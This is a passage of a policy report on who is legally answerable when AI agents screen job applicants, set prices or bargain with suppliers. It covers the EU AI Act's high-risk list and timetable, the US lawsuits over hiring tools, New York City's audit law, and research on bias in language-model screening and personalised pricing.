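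Annex III also lists emotion recognition based on biometric data. An agent that offered larger discounts to shoppers whose faces showed hesitation would be high-risk because it read their emotions, not because it set a price. So would a bargaining agent that inferred a supplier's mood from their voice on the phone. An agent that inferred the mood from the wording of an email would fall outside this entry, because the Commission does not treat typed text as biometric data.

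No entry covers buying goods from suppliers. Several entries, including the one for hiring, apply only to natural persons, and the Commission excludes systems meant to assess only companies. The position is less clear when the supplier works alone, because the employment entries extend to self-employment. According to a footnote in the draft, a system for evaluating tenders is not high-risk merely because it could pick a sole trader's offer, but it is high-risk if in effect it selects, excludes or evaluates the person instead of the proposal.

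Annex III also lists systems that make decisions affecting the terms of work-related relationships. The Commission counts pay among those terms and extends the entry to self-employed people whose position is comparable to that of workers. An agent that negotiated hourly rates with self-employed furniture fitters, who depend on Larkfield for most of their work, would therefore probably be high-risk. It would not be high-risk if it negotiated with a fitting company instead, even if the same people did the work.

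A self-employed upholsterer who sells chairs to several shops is probably not covered, at least if the agent compares only prices and delivery times. The draft isn't quite consistent about sole traders. The Commission counts them as natural persons, but in a credit example it excludes a system that scores the owner of an unincorporated business using only business data.

Ordinary pricing and bargaining still come under the Act's bans, such as those on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. Larkfield must also take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, although in July 2026 the European Union dropped the requirement that companies ensure a sufficient level. The Act requires little else for an agent that sets prices without talking to anyone.

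### What the outsider receives

The table shows the legal position once the duties for high-risk systems apply. It covers only agents that fall outside the exemption for older systems.

| What the agent does | On the Annex III list? | Notice that a high-risk system is in use (Article 26(11)) | Disclosure that it is a machine (Article 50) | Explanation (Article 86) | Complaint (Article 85) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
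| Screens applicants | Yes | Yes | If it converses with them | Yes | Yes |
| Sets ordinary retail prices | No | No | Only if it chats with the shopper | No | Only about a ban or another general rule |
| Checks credit and sets its price | Probably | Probably | Only if it chats with the shopper | Probably | Yes |
| Bargains with supplier companies | No | No | Yes, to the person it writes to | No | About missing disclosure or another general rule |
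| Bargains over pay with dependent fitters | Probably | Probably | Yes | Probably | Yes |

Article 26(11) requires the deployer to tell people that a high-risk system is making or assisting a decision about them. Under recital 93, the notice should also include the system's purpose, the type of decision it makes and the right to an explanation. The notice does not have to reveal an applicant's score. If a provider validly exempts a system under Article 6(3), neither this duty nor the other high-risk duties apply.

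Article 50 requires disclosure whether or not a system is high-risk. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Chatbots are the standard example, as in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, a scholarly note on the Act. The salesperson who reads the bargaining agent's emails is a natural person even though her employer is a company, so she should learn that she is writing to a machine. A shopper who only sees a price does not interact with the system directly, so the duty does not apply. Whether a job applicant must be told depends on the design, since a chatbot interview is an interaction but a single rejection email may not be.

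Article 85 is the widest of the four provisions. Any person or company with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account in its work. The article doesn't entitle the complainant to a ruling or compensation. The complaint must also concern an infringement, and Larkfield does not infringe the Act merely by charging one shopper €20 more than another for the same lamp.

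The right to an explanation requires more of the company but covers fewer people. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it applies only when the deployer based its decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

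A rejected applicant could well meet these conditions, but an explanation does not reopen the application. The right also applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, takes this to mean that the right to an explanation under data protection law takes precedence over Article 86.

An applicant may also get help from a public body that enforces equality law. According to the European Union, the July 2026 amendment lets such a body obtain the documentation the Act requires through the market surveillance authority, which must ask the provider or deployer for it if necessary. This would help in a dispute about biased screening, because Larkfield must document its screening agent. The Act requires no technical file for the pricing agent, so the authority may have nothing to pass on.

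### Who must assess effects on fundamental rights

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must identify who is likely to be affected, what harm might follow and what they will do if it occurs. The duty covers public bodies, private entities that provide public services, and deployers of the listed systems for credit, life insurance and health insurance, according to the text reproduced in Springlex's *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* (2024).

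An ordinary private employer such as Larkfield does not have to assess how a hiring agent will affect applicants' rights before using it. The Act would require that assessment if a city council screened applicants with an identical agent, or if Larkfield used a high-risk system to decide which shoppers could pay for a sofa in instalments.

Larkfield must manage risks to fundamental rights because it is the provider of its own screening agent. The gap is therefore smaller when a company builds an agent in-house than when a private employer buys a finished one. The vendor of a finished agent assesses the risks in general, but nobody has to assess them for that employer's applicants. In 2026 the European Union made the fundamental rights assessment easier by letting deployers reuse parts of their data protection assessments, but it did not require more deployers to do one.

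### When a deployer becomes a provider

A company that buys a system can take on the provider's duties under Article 25. The Commission describes three ways this can happen: the company puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

If Larkfield bought a CV-screening tool and renamed it "Larkfield Match", it would take on the provider's duties, although its contract with the vendor could allocate the work differently. If it used complaint-sorting software to rank job applicants, it would become a provider by changing the software's purpose. But if it used the same software to set prices, Article 25 would not make it a provider, because neither sorting complaints nor setting prices is on the list.

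After such a change, the original vendor is no longer the provider of that system. The European Union's 2026 amendment specifies the help the vendor then owes the new provider, which includes documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. A vendor that fails to cooperate can now be fined. The vendor owes none of this help if it has clearly said that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

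Together, this exception and the draft guidelines let a vendor that carefully rules out hiring keep its general tool off the high-risk list and also escape the duty to cooperate. If Larkfield uses the tool for hiring anyway, it becomes the provider of a system whose workings it may not be able to examine. That is fair to the vendor, but the applicant then depends on a company that knows less about the system than the vendor does and has already ignored the vendor's instructions.

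If Larkfield builds the screening agent itself, it has the provider's duties from the start. It must assess the agent's risks, write technical documentation, provide for logging and human oversight, test the agent's accuracy, and run a quality management system. Article 16, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, also requires Larkfield to put its name on the agent or the accompanying documents, but an applicant will normally see neither the agent nor the documents.

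The company also checks its own compliance. The European Union notes in the 2026 amendment that only biometric systems in Annex III may require an outside assessor. Larkfield therefore decides what its screening agent is for, whether Annex III lists that purpose, whether an exception applies and whether the agent meets the requirements. A vendor does the same for a product it sells, but its customers can at least ask to see the results.

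A provider's duty to register its system depends on how it classifies that system. If it finds the system high-risk, it must register it in an EU database. If it claims an exemption, it must still register the system and must also record its reasons. In 2026, the European Union shortened the public entry for exempted systems by deleting the summary of those reasons and the list of countries where the system is available. A provider that decides its system was never on the list of high-risk uses doesn't have to register it or document that decision.

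Market surveillance authorities can examine a company's classification, order corrections and fine a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid its duties. But they first need a reason to look, and an applicant who doesn't know about the agent can't give them one. This safeguard therefore works better against a vendor with a public website than against a company that builds an internal tool and wrongly leaves it unregistered.

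### The timetable after July 2026

The European Union postponed the duties for systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The postponement covers the classification rules, the technical requirements, and the duties of providers and deployers, including the notice to applicants under Article 26(11) and the assessment of effects on rights under Article 27.

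This delay did not cover Article 50, whose transparency duties generally apply from 2 August 2026, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes. The exception was that systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the duty to mark AI-generated content. So a salesperson who deals with Larkfield's bargaining agent already has a right that the Act does not yet give to rejected job applicants.

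Article 86 is outside the postponed part of the Act, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, which predates the amendment, gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. But the right applies only when a high-risk system is involved, and the rule that makes the listed systems high-risk does not apply until December 2027. An applicant could argue that the annex alone identifies the systems it covers. More probably, the right has formally taken effect but cannot be used yet.

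The exemption for older systems may matter more than the delay. Under Article 111(2), if a high-risk system was put into service before the new starting date, the Act applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. The Act's bans apply regardless. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but private employers have no such deadline.

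If Larkfield first uses its screening agent in November 2027 and does not change the design, an applicant in 2031 may therefore have no right under the Act to notice or an explanation. According to the European Union's recitals, if one unit was lawfully in service before the cutoff date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. Larkfield could therefore probably introduce the agent in more of its shops without losing the exemption. A rival that put an identical agent into service in January 2028 would have to comply in full.

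It is hard to tell when an agent's design has changed significantly. Recital 177 equates this with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly by what the provider planned for in its first conformity assessment, and an exempt agent may never have had one. Replacing the rented model that the agent runs on would seem to be a significant change, while correcting a sentence in its instructions would not. A new instruction to favour applicants without career breaks is harder to classify, because it alters one line of text but could change the outcome for thousands of people.

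### The case for a short list and a late start

The European Union justified the delay by pointing out that technical standards, national authorities and the arrangements for assessing conformity were all late. Companies would have had to spend money to meet requirements such as accuracy and robustness before anyone had agreed how to measure them, and some might have had to do the work twice. Countries might also have applied the rules differently. These are good reasons to postpone the technical requirements.

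They are much weaker reasons to postpone notice. Larkfield does not need a European standard to tell applicants that software screens them, and it could add that sentence to its application form in an afternoon. A public body can also consider who might suffer from a system it is about to use before technical standards are finished. The amendment postponed these duties along with the difficult ones, and its recitals contain no estimate of the harm to the people affected by the delay. If Larkfield's agent rejects 40,000 applicants a year, it will reject about 53,000 during the extra sixteen months.

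The Commission argues that the short list keeps the rules targeted and proportionate and spares most systems an unnecessary burden. Almost any shop that sells online may soon use some AI to set its prices. Requiring each shop to have a technical file, a risk management system and a quality management system would be expensive, and would burden small shops most. An unfair price for a lamp usually costs the buyer a few euros, which is much less serious than losing a livelihood through an unfair rejection. Consumer, competition, equality and data protection law also still apply.

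The argument against the list is that it misses real harm. The European Union accepts in the 2026 amendment that systems outside the high-risk category, such as tools that assess applications for public permits and licences, can have biases likely to damage fundamental rights or lead to discrimination. The amendment therefore allows the providers and deployers of such systems to process sensitive personal data, under strict safeguards, to find and correct bias, but it does not require them to look for it. Larkfield may test whether its pricing agent charges some ethnic groups more, but the amendment does not oblige it to.

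Some of the boundaries are also hard to justify by the size of the harm. Many people need a car to get to work and must insure it by law, but an agent that sets the price of car insurance is outside the list. A small workshop that sells most of its output to Larkfield could close after a bad contract, yet it has less protection than a fitter bargaining over an hourly rate. Small losses can also add up when an agent sets millions of prices.

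Both sides have a point, because the Act imposes the full set of technical duties, notice and explanation together on listed systems, and none of them on unlisted ones. The cost of technical files is a reason to keep the list short, but not to withhold a one-sentence notice from a shopper whose price depends on what she has browsed. A legislator could require notice for more systems without extending the other duties.

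The Commission reviews the list every year. Under Article 7, it can add a use only if the use falls within one of the eight existing areas and poses a risk at least equivalent to that of the uses already listed. Individual pricing of electricity or rented housing might qualify, since the Commission counts both as essential services. Lamps and contracts between companies fit none of the eight areas, so the European Parliament and the member states would have to amend the Act to add them.

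## Who answers when an agent screens job applicants?

In the United States, an employer is liable under discrimination law for the agent that screens its applicants, whether it bought the agent or built it. The vendor may be liable too, a theory that a federal court in California has found plausible but on which no applicant has yet won a case. Proof is the bigger obstacle, because few applicants know that software rejected them and even fewer can show why. In the EU, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will not apply to hiring agents until December 2027.

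### From application to rejection

Suppose a 52-year-old forklift driver applies for a warehouse job in Ohio with Larkfield, a company that screens applicants with a tool it bought from a vendor. Weeks earlier, Larkfield's managers wrote the job posting, turned on the tool and decided what should happen to weak candidates. The vendor's software now compares the driver's résumé with the posting.

Workday, a large American supplier of human-resources software, has described in court a feature that compares applicants' skills with job postings. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the feature extracts skills from the posting and the application, then reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", unless the result is pending or it cannot produce a score. Customers can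 turn it off. Workday therefore determines what counts as a match but leaves the employer to decide how a "low" rating affects the applicant.

If Larkfield has set the system to reject everyone marked "low", no recruiter takes part in the driver's rejection. If a recruiter makes the final choice, she may start with the strong candidates on a list of 300 and never reach the driver, who is at number 240.

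Even a recruiter who reads every file may follow the software's recommendations. *No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 study by Kyra Wilson and colleagues, tested this in an experiment in which 528 people chose candidates for 16 occupations using simulated AI recommendations. Participants given no recommendations or neutral ones selected white, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90 percent of cases. Recruiters who know the job well might resist more than the participants did, but they also have less time for each file.

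If Larkfield builds the agent itself, its own engineers take on the vendor's role. If they build it on a rented model, the model's developer also has some influence, because the model may favour certain names or writing styles. But the developer did not write the posting or set the cut-off, and may not know that Larkfield uses the model for hiring.

### Why the employer is liable either way

Three federal statutes matter most here. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, sex and several other characteristics, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects people aged 40 and over, and the Americans with Disabilities Act covers disability. They apply to companies with at least 15 employees (20 for the age discrimination law) and govern how those companies treat applicants, including when they use a screening tool that they built in-house and do not sell.

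Buying a screening tool does not protect the employer from liability either. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), the same California court repeated the established rule that employers cannot escape liability by delegating functions such as hiring to a third party.

An applicant can sue for disparate treatment or disparate impact. Disparate treatment means intentional discrimination, which is hard to show when a model made the choice and nobody at the company knew how. Disparate impact does not require intent, but the applicant must show that a specific practice or criterion caused a significant disadvantage for a protected group.

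Suppose 6,000 people under 40 and 4,000 older people apply to Larkfield in a year. The agent passes 1,800 of the younger group (30 percent) and 800 of the older group (20 percent). The older group's rate is two thirds of the younger group's, below the four fifths that courts and auditors often use as a rough warning line. The driver would still have to link the gap to the agent, since Larkfield might show that a licence requirement in the posting caused it.

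Even then, Larkfield could defend itself. In a race or sex case, it would have to prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. In an age case, it would need only a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier to show. The driver also starts with only a rejection email, and he can usually get Larkfield's pass rates for all 10,000 applicants only by suing first.

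The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) can investigate an applicant's complaint without charge, but it has largely withdrawn from disparate-impact cases. President Trump told agencies in April 2025 to give such cases low priority. In June 2026 the Justice Department's legal advisers concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of Title VII's disparate-impact provisions was unconstitutional. *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote* (Maatman, Mardueño and Palacios, 2026) predicts that the agency will decline such complaints and issue letters that allow the applicant to sue. *Judge Tosses Worker Suit Over EEOC Disparate Impact Pivot* (Gurrieri, 2025) reports that a judge dismissed a former Amazon delivery driver's challenge to the agency's refusal to investigate. Private applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims because Title VII itself provides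 for them, but they now have to pay for the investigation themselves.

### Mobley v. Workday and the vendor as agent

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's screening tools, and that all of them rejected him. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within an hour. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

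Workday replied that it sells software and that the statutes bind employers. Judge Rita Lin disagreed in July 2024. All three statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. She held that a vendor can be such an agent if the employer delegates a traditional employer function to it, such as rejecting candidates, even if software performs that function. She rejected Mobley's alternative theory that Workday is an employment agency, because he had not adequately alleged that it finds workers for employers.

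The judge's best argument was a hypothetical case in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out every graduate of historically Black colleges, and the employers who use it have no idea. The employers lack intent, so if the statutes don't cover the vendor, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination, even though the vendor intended it. Workday argued that the word "agent" only makes employers responsible for what their agents do. The judge found that Workday had raised this argument too late and that it contradicted the wording of the statutes.

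Under this theory, a vendor would probably not be an agent if its program only discarded applicants without a forklift licence because Larkfield told it to. Mobley's complaint was plausible because it described software that takes part in the decision, rather than applying the employer's criteria "in a rote way". The developer of a rented model may not be an agent either, because Larkfield writes the instructions and gives the developer no hiring function in any ordinary sense. A developer that advertised its model for sorting résumés would be more exposed to liability.

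In May 2025 the judge let Mobley's age claim proceed provisionally as a collective action, which other applicants can choose to join. It covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday's platform from 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Workday objected that employers use its tools in different ways and that applicants' qualifications vary. The judge answered that all the applicants share the central issue of whether the system puts older people at a disadvantage. The standard at this stage is low, and Workday can later ask her to break up the group. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) cites court filings for a figure of about 1.1 billion applications rejected using the software. That figure counts applications, so it includes many people more than once.

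Two months later the judge refused to exclude people screened by HiredScore, a product that Workday acquired after the suit began, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Denies Workday's Bid to Narrow AI-Powered Age Bias Claims* (2025). People who could join the suit were hard to identify because Workday did not want to reveal its customers. In a *Notice of Tentative Ruling*, the court proposed that applicants type in the employers' names themselves. They would have to remember where they had applied up to five years earlier and guess which of those companies used Workday. The deadline for joining was 7 March 2026, and by April there were thousands of plaintiffs, according to Mealey's *Workday, AI Hiring Plaintiffs Dispute Need For Immediate Appeal* (2026).

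On 6 March 2026 the judge decided that job applicants, as well as employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the age statute. The federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have held the opposite, HR Dive reports. A rejected applicant would therefore probably lose such a claim in Chicago or Miami, though it can go forward in San Francisco.

In June, the judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, so the company does not have to give it to the plaintiffs, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Workday says publicly that it tests its products rigorously to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. That may be true, but the plaintiffs cannot check those tests and will have to do their own analysis of whatever data they obtain.

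Three weeks later the judge let the claims under California's discrimination law proceed, even for applicants who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) explains that under this law a vendor is directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customer is liable. The judge also kept a claim that the software can infer illness from "proxy indicators" such as medical leave. She dismissed a claim of bias against Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs added it without permission.

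She struck out the plaintiffs' other new theory for the same reason. They had argued that Workday was liable as an ordinary employer because it used the disputed procedures to choose its own staff. That claim would have tested a company's use of its own screening tool, but she did not rule on its merits.

In July 2026 the judge refused Workday an early appeal on the age question. Discovery, in which each side must give the other evidence, was continuing, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. Workday says the claims are false and that its tools look only at job qualifications, not at traits such as race or age. This is a good defense against a claim of intentional discrimination but a weaker one against a claim of disparate impact, because a tool that never sees applicants'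 ages can still mark them down for having a degree from 1995.

### Suing the employer, or suing over the report

Arshon Harper sued the employer, the more familiar defendant. He had applied for about 150 jobs at the broadcaster Sirius XM, which turned him down for all but one, according to National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Bias* (2025). His lawsuit, filed in Michigan in August 2025, alleges both intentional race discrimination and disparate impact. He says the company's screening tool, from the vendor iCIMS, scores applicants on schools, home zip codes and work history, which can stand in for race.

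Harper does not need an agency theory, because Sirius XM is plainly an employer. Unlike Mobley, he has to explain only one company's hiring. But a victory would bind only Sirius XM, and iCIMS could keep selling the same tool to others.

He filed the complaint himself, and lawyers joined within two months. PacerMonitor's copy of the court record shows that Sirius XM asked in January 2026 for judgment on the written pleadings, before any evidence was presented, and that both sides had finished their arguments by March. Metz Lewis' *The Monday Coffee Brief* (2026) reports that in August the case was still at an early stage and the court had made no factual findings.

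The same record shows that Harper's lawyers attached three iCIMS product guides to their reply, including one on how iCIMS software supports compliance with New York City's law on hiring tools. If Sirius XM had built the tool itself, Harper would have had the same legal claim but probably no such guides to attach.

Eightfold AI's software ranks candidates for large employers. In January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued the company under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 statute on the files that companies keep and sell about people. Their case does not raise the question of bias. They claim that Eightfold secretly scored applicants' "likelihood of success" from 0 to 5, according to Epstein Becker Green's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) reports that the company allegedly drew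 partly on data from social media profiles and gave applicants no chance to correct errors.

If a court agrees that these scores are consumer reports, applicants would be entitled to disclosure, a request for their consent and a way to dispute mistakes. They would not have to prove that the software disadvantaged any group. These rights are close to what the forklift driver would want first, since he doesn't yet know whether he was discriminated against.

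Eightfold has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the statute does not apply to software that employers build into their own systems to analyse information from applicants for internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). The argument is stronger for a tool that reads only the application form than for one that gathers outside data.

The statute applies only when someone supplies reports to a third party. If Larkfield's engineers built an agent that scored applicants from their application forms, there would be no outside agency and no report, so the driver would have none of these rights. Discrimination law treats bought and in-house tools alike, but credit-reporting law, like a product law that applies only after a sale, can miss tools a company builds for its own use.

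### New York City's audit duty

Applicants can sue only after the harm has happened, and only if somebody suspects it. New York City tried to make evidence available earlier with Local Law 144, which it has enforced since July 2023. The law applies when an employer or employment agency uses an automated tool, whether built in-house or bought, to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions about hiring or promotion in the city.

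An independent auditor must have tested the tool within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects, or scores highly, people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and the employer publishes a summary. The employer must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer may publish a bad result and keep using the tool, although applicants could use that result as evidence if they sued. The audit does not cover age or disability, so it would not have revealed the age-related disadvantages that Mobley alleges.

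Lucas Wright and colleagues examined the first months in *Null Compliance*, published in 2024. They had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

Employers that have published no audit may not be breaking the law. Under the city's rules, a tool "substantially assists" a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that says its recruiters weigh the score equally with experience can therefore decide that the law does not apply to it, and it does not have to tell anyone or record its reasons. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law, has no such tool, or has judged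 its tool exempt.

The same discretion makes the published audits hard to interpret. Nearly all of them reported ratios above four fifths, which could mean that the tools were fair or that employers with worse figures decided they were exempt.

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received two complaints in two years and had found one problem among the 32 companies it reviewed. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. They also called the city's public hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, and three quarters of the calls did not reach the right office.

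The audit duty failed for two reasons, which its supporters could fix separately. The employer decides whether the law applies to it, much as a provider does under the EU's high-risk list, and the city waited for complaints from people who could not have known they had grounds to complain. A broader trigger, such as any use of a score in hiring, would remove most of the first problem, but it would also cover many tools that hardly matter.

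Even an honest audit can miss bias. Sellers describes research from Stanford University which found that a tool can pass in the aggregate and still systematically screen out Black applicants, among others. One way this could happen is if the audit averages results across different jobs. Suppose an agent passes 50 of 100 white applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants for warehouse jobs, and 30 of 100 white applicants and 50 of 100 Black applicants for shop jobs. Both groups have an overall pass rate of 40 percent, so an audit of overall rates would find no difference, even though Black applicants for warehouse jobs pass at three fifths of the white rate.

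### Illinois and California

Illinois and California have built rules on AI into their existing discrimination laws. Illinois amended its Human Rights Act through HB 3773, in force since January 2026. The amendment bars employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in recruitment, hiring and other employment decisions, or using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. Employers must also give notice that they use AI in these decisions. Illinois has no threshold like New York's, so an employer can't avoid the duty by saying that a recruiter made the final decision.

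The Illinois notice provision covers recruitment and hiring, so it would make little sense if applicants received no notice. But it refers to notice to an "employee", and an employer could argue that this excludes applicants.

California's regulations, in force since October 2025, clarify how the state's existing law applies to automated systems that make employment decisions or help people make them. Employers must keep related records for four years. A court can consider whether an employer tested for bias, and how well, which gives companies a reason to test. The regulations also define an employer's agent to include a business that screens applicants on its behalf, including through automated systems, which supports the theory in *Mobley* under state law. The regulations do not require notice to applicants.

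| Law | What makes it apply | Does it reach a tool built in-house? | What the applicant receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal discrimination statutes | An employer's treatment of applicants | Yes | A claim, if she can prove intent or disparate impact |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | A third party supplies a report on her | Probably not | Disclosure, a request for consent and a way to correct errors |
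| New York City's Local Law 144 | Use of a tool that largely decides | Yes | Advance notice and a published audit summary |
| Illinois HB 3773 | Use of AI in recruitment or hiring | Yes | Notice, probably, and a discrimination claim |
| California's regulations | Discrimination involving an automated system | Yes | A discrimination claim and preserved records |

None of the laws that cover in-house tools requires the company to tell the driver why he was rejected. Under Illinois's notice requirement, he would at least learn that there was an agent to ask about. California's record-keeping requirement would help him more once he had a lawyer, because it is almost impossible to sue a company that has deleted its scores.

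### How biased are the models?

Experiments regularly find bias in language models, but its direction varies from one experiment to another. In a 2025 study in *PNAS Nexus*, Jiafu An and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 invented résumés with randomly assigned names that suggested race and sex. The models gave higher scores to women than to men with similar qualifications, and lower scores to Black men. At a typical cut-off, these differences would change an applicant's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

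In a 2025 paper on fairness in language models, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks made the task of screening applicants more realistic by adding details such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to be highly selective. Models that had seemed fair in simple tests then favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percent. Telling the models not to discriminate did not reliably help. Adjusting the models' internal representations of race and sex brought the gap below 2.5 percent in every case.

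If a paragraph about company culture can change who gets an interview, as these results suggest, Larkfield can infer little about its own agent from a clean result on the vendor's test of the rented model. Only Larkfield can test the finished agent with its own instructions, and it would have to repeat the test whenever it changed them. Companies have since replaced the models in both experiments, so the sizes of these gaps are probably out of date, and the sensitivity to context is the more useful finding.

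In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, also from 2025, Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang studied a newer kind of bias. They gave models pairs of résumés for the same person, one written by a human and one rewritten by a model, and asked which was better. The models tended to prefer their own versions, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified candidates who submitted human-written résumés. Simple measures that made it harder for a model to recognise its own writing cut the bias by more than half.

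Discrimination law does not clearly address this, because neither people who write their own résumés nor people who use a chatbot the agent doesn't favor are a protected group. The driver would have a claim only if he could show that the preference worked against, say, older applicants because fewer of them use AI. Otherwise the employer may lawfully reject him because of the preference, even though it benefits neither of them.

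### Compared with human recruiters

People are biased too. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest American companies for *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). Applicants with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back than those with distinctively white names. A 2017 review by Lincoln Quillian and colleagues combined field experiments going back to 1989. White applicants received on average 36 percent more callbacks than equally qualified Black applicants, and the gap had not narrowed over that period.

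An agent doesn't have to be perfect to improve on that record. It reads the last application as carefully as the first. A company can also run the same 10,000 résumés through it twice with only the names changed, which nobody can do with a recruiter, and can correct the agent everywhere at once.

Some field evidence suggests that automation can help applicants. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel ran an experiment in 2025 with about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. An AI voice agent interviewed some applicants, and human recruiters interviewed others. Those the agent interviewed received 12 percent more job offers and were 17 percent more likely to still be in the job after a month. When applicants had a choice, 78 percent chose the agent. But the agent only asked the questions, and human recruiters made the hiring decisions in both groups. The result therefore supports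 using AI to gather better information about applicants much more strongly than it supports letting AI reject them.

The best reason for caution is that employers using the same tool may reject the same applicants. Kline and colleagues found that about a fifth of the companies were responsible for nearly half of the callbacks that Black applicants lost, so a driver turned away by one prejudiced recruiter can hope for better at the next warehouse. If both warehouses use the same tool, he may get the same answer. Mobley says this happened to him more than 100 times. Any bias in an agent that Larkfield built for itself would affect only Larkfield's applicants, but applicants to other companies could not help the driver discover it.

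## Who answers when an agent sets prices?

Most pricing laws apply to what a company does with a price, so a retailer that builds its own pricing agent generally has the same duties as one that buys it. These laws address two harms. One is the use of a shopper's personal data to set a price just for her. EU law and New York State require companies to disclose such prices, and several US states and cities moved to restrict them in 2026. The other is higher prices for everybody when sellers' systems coordinate. Antitrust law generally forbids this only if the sellers have agreed to it, but experiments suggest that AI agents can keep prices high without an agreement. The EU AI Act adds little, since retail pricing is not on its high-risk list.

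### A price for one shopper

To tailor a price, an agent estimates how likely a shopper is to buy at each price and picks the price with the highest expected profit. It can base this estimate on how the shopper browses, without knowing their income. Suppose Larkfield pays €40 for a lamp. One shopper has looked at it three times this week, and the agent estimates a 60 percent chance that she will buy it at €70 and a 50 percent chance at €80. The expected profit is €18 at €70 and €20 at €80, so the agent offers her the lamp for €80. Another shopper has sorted the page by price, and the agent estimates his chances of buying at 40 percent and 10 percent. The expected profit is €12 at €70 and €4 at €80, so the agent offers him the lamp for €70.

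This practice is usually called surveillance pricing in the United States. In July 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered eight companies to describe the pricing tools they offered. Early findings from its staff (FTC, 2025) draw on documents from six of them, including Mastercard, Accenture and McKinsey. The six had at least 250 clients in total, including grocers, clothing retailers and furnishing stores. The tools could use a shopper's location, past purchases and browsing, including how far she scrolled and whether she highlighted a product's name with her mouse.

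A tool can change what a shopper pays without changing the price on the page. The FTC staff describe a pharmacy that leaves regular customers out of a promotion because they would probably buy anyway, and a shop that shows new parents the more expensive baby thermometers first. Several vendors claimed that their tools raised clients' revenue by 2 to 5 percent, and several claimed that their tools raised margins by 1 to 4 percent.

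These figures come partly from marketing materials, and many of the staff's examples, including the pharmacy and the thermometers, are hypothetical. Some of the companies objected that their tools did not set individual prices. Ferguson (2025), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, complained that the outgoing Democratic majority had rushed out the summaries after a couple of months of document production. The findings are therefore good evidence of what the tools can do, but they don't reliably show how often shops use them to charge somebody more.

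The FTC also studied only intermediaries, so its findings would not cover a retailer that built its own pricing agent. FTC staff noted that the intermediaries' clients often supplied their own customer data, so a retailer like Larkfield may already have much of the data it would need to build an agent without a vendor.

### What the Instacart test found

Consumer groups have tested prices directly. For *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative worked with Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union to recruit 437 shoppers in four US cities. The shoppers added the same items from the same store to their carts on Instacart, a grocery delivery app, at the same time, without buying them. Gardner and Gedye (2026), who presented the work to a United Nations group, describe five controlled experiments in September 2025, with prices recorded in screenshots.

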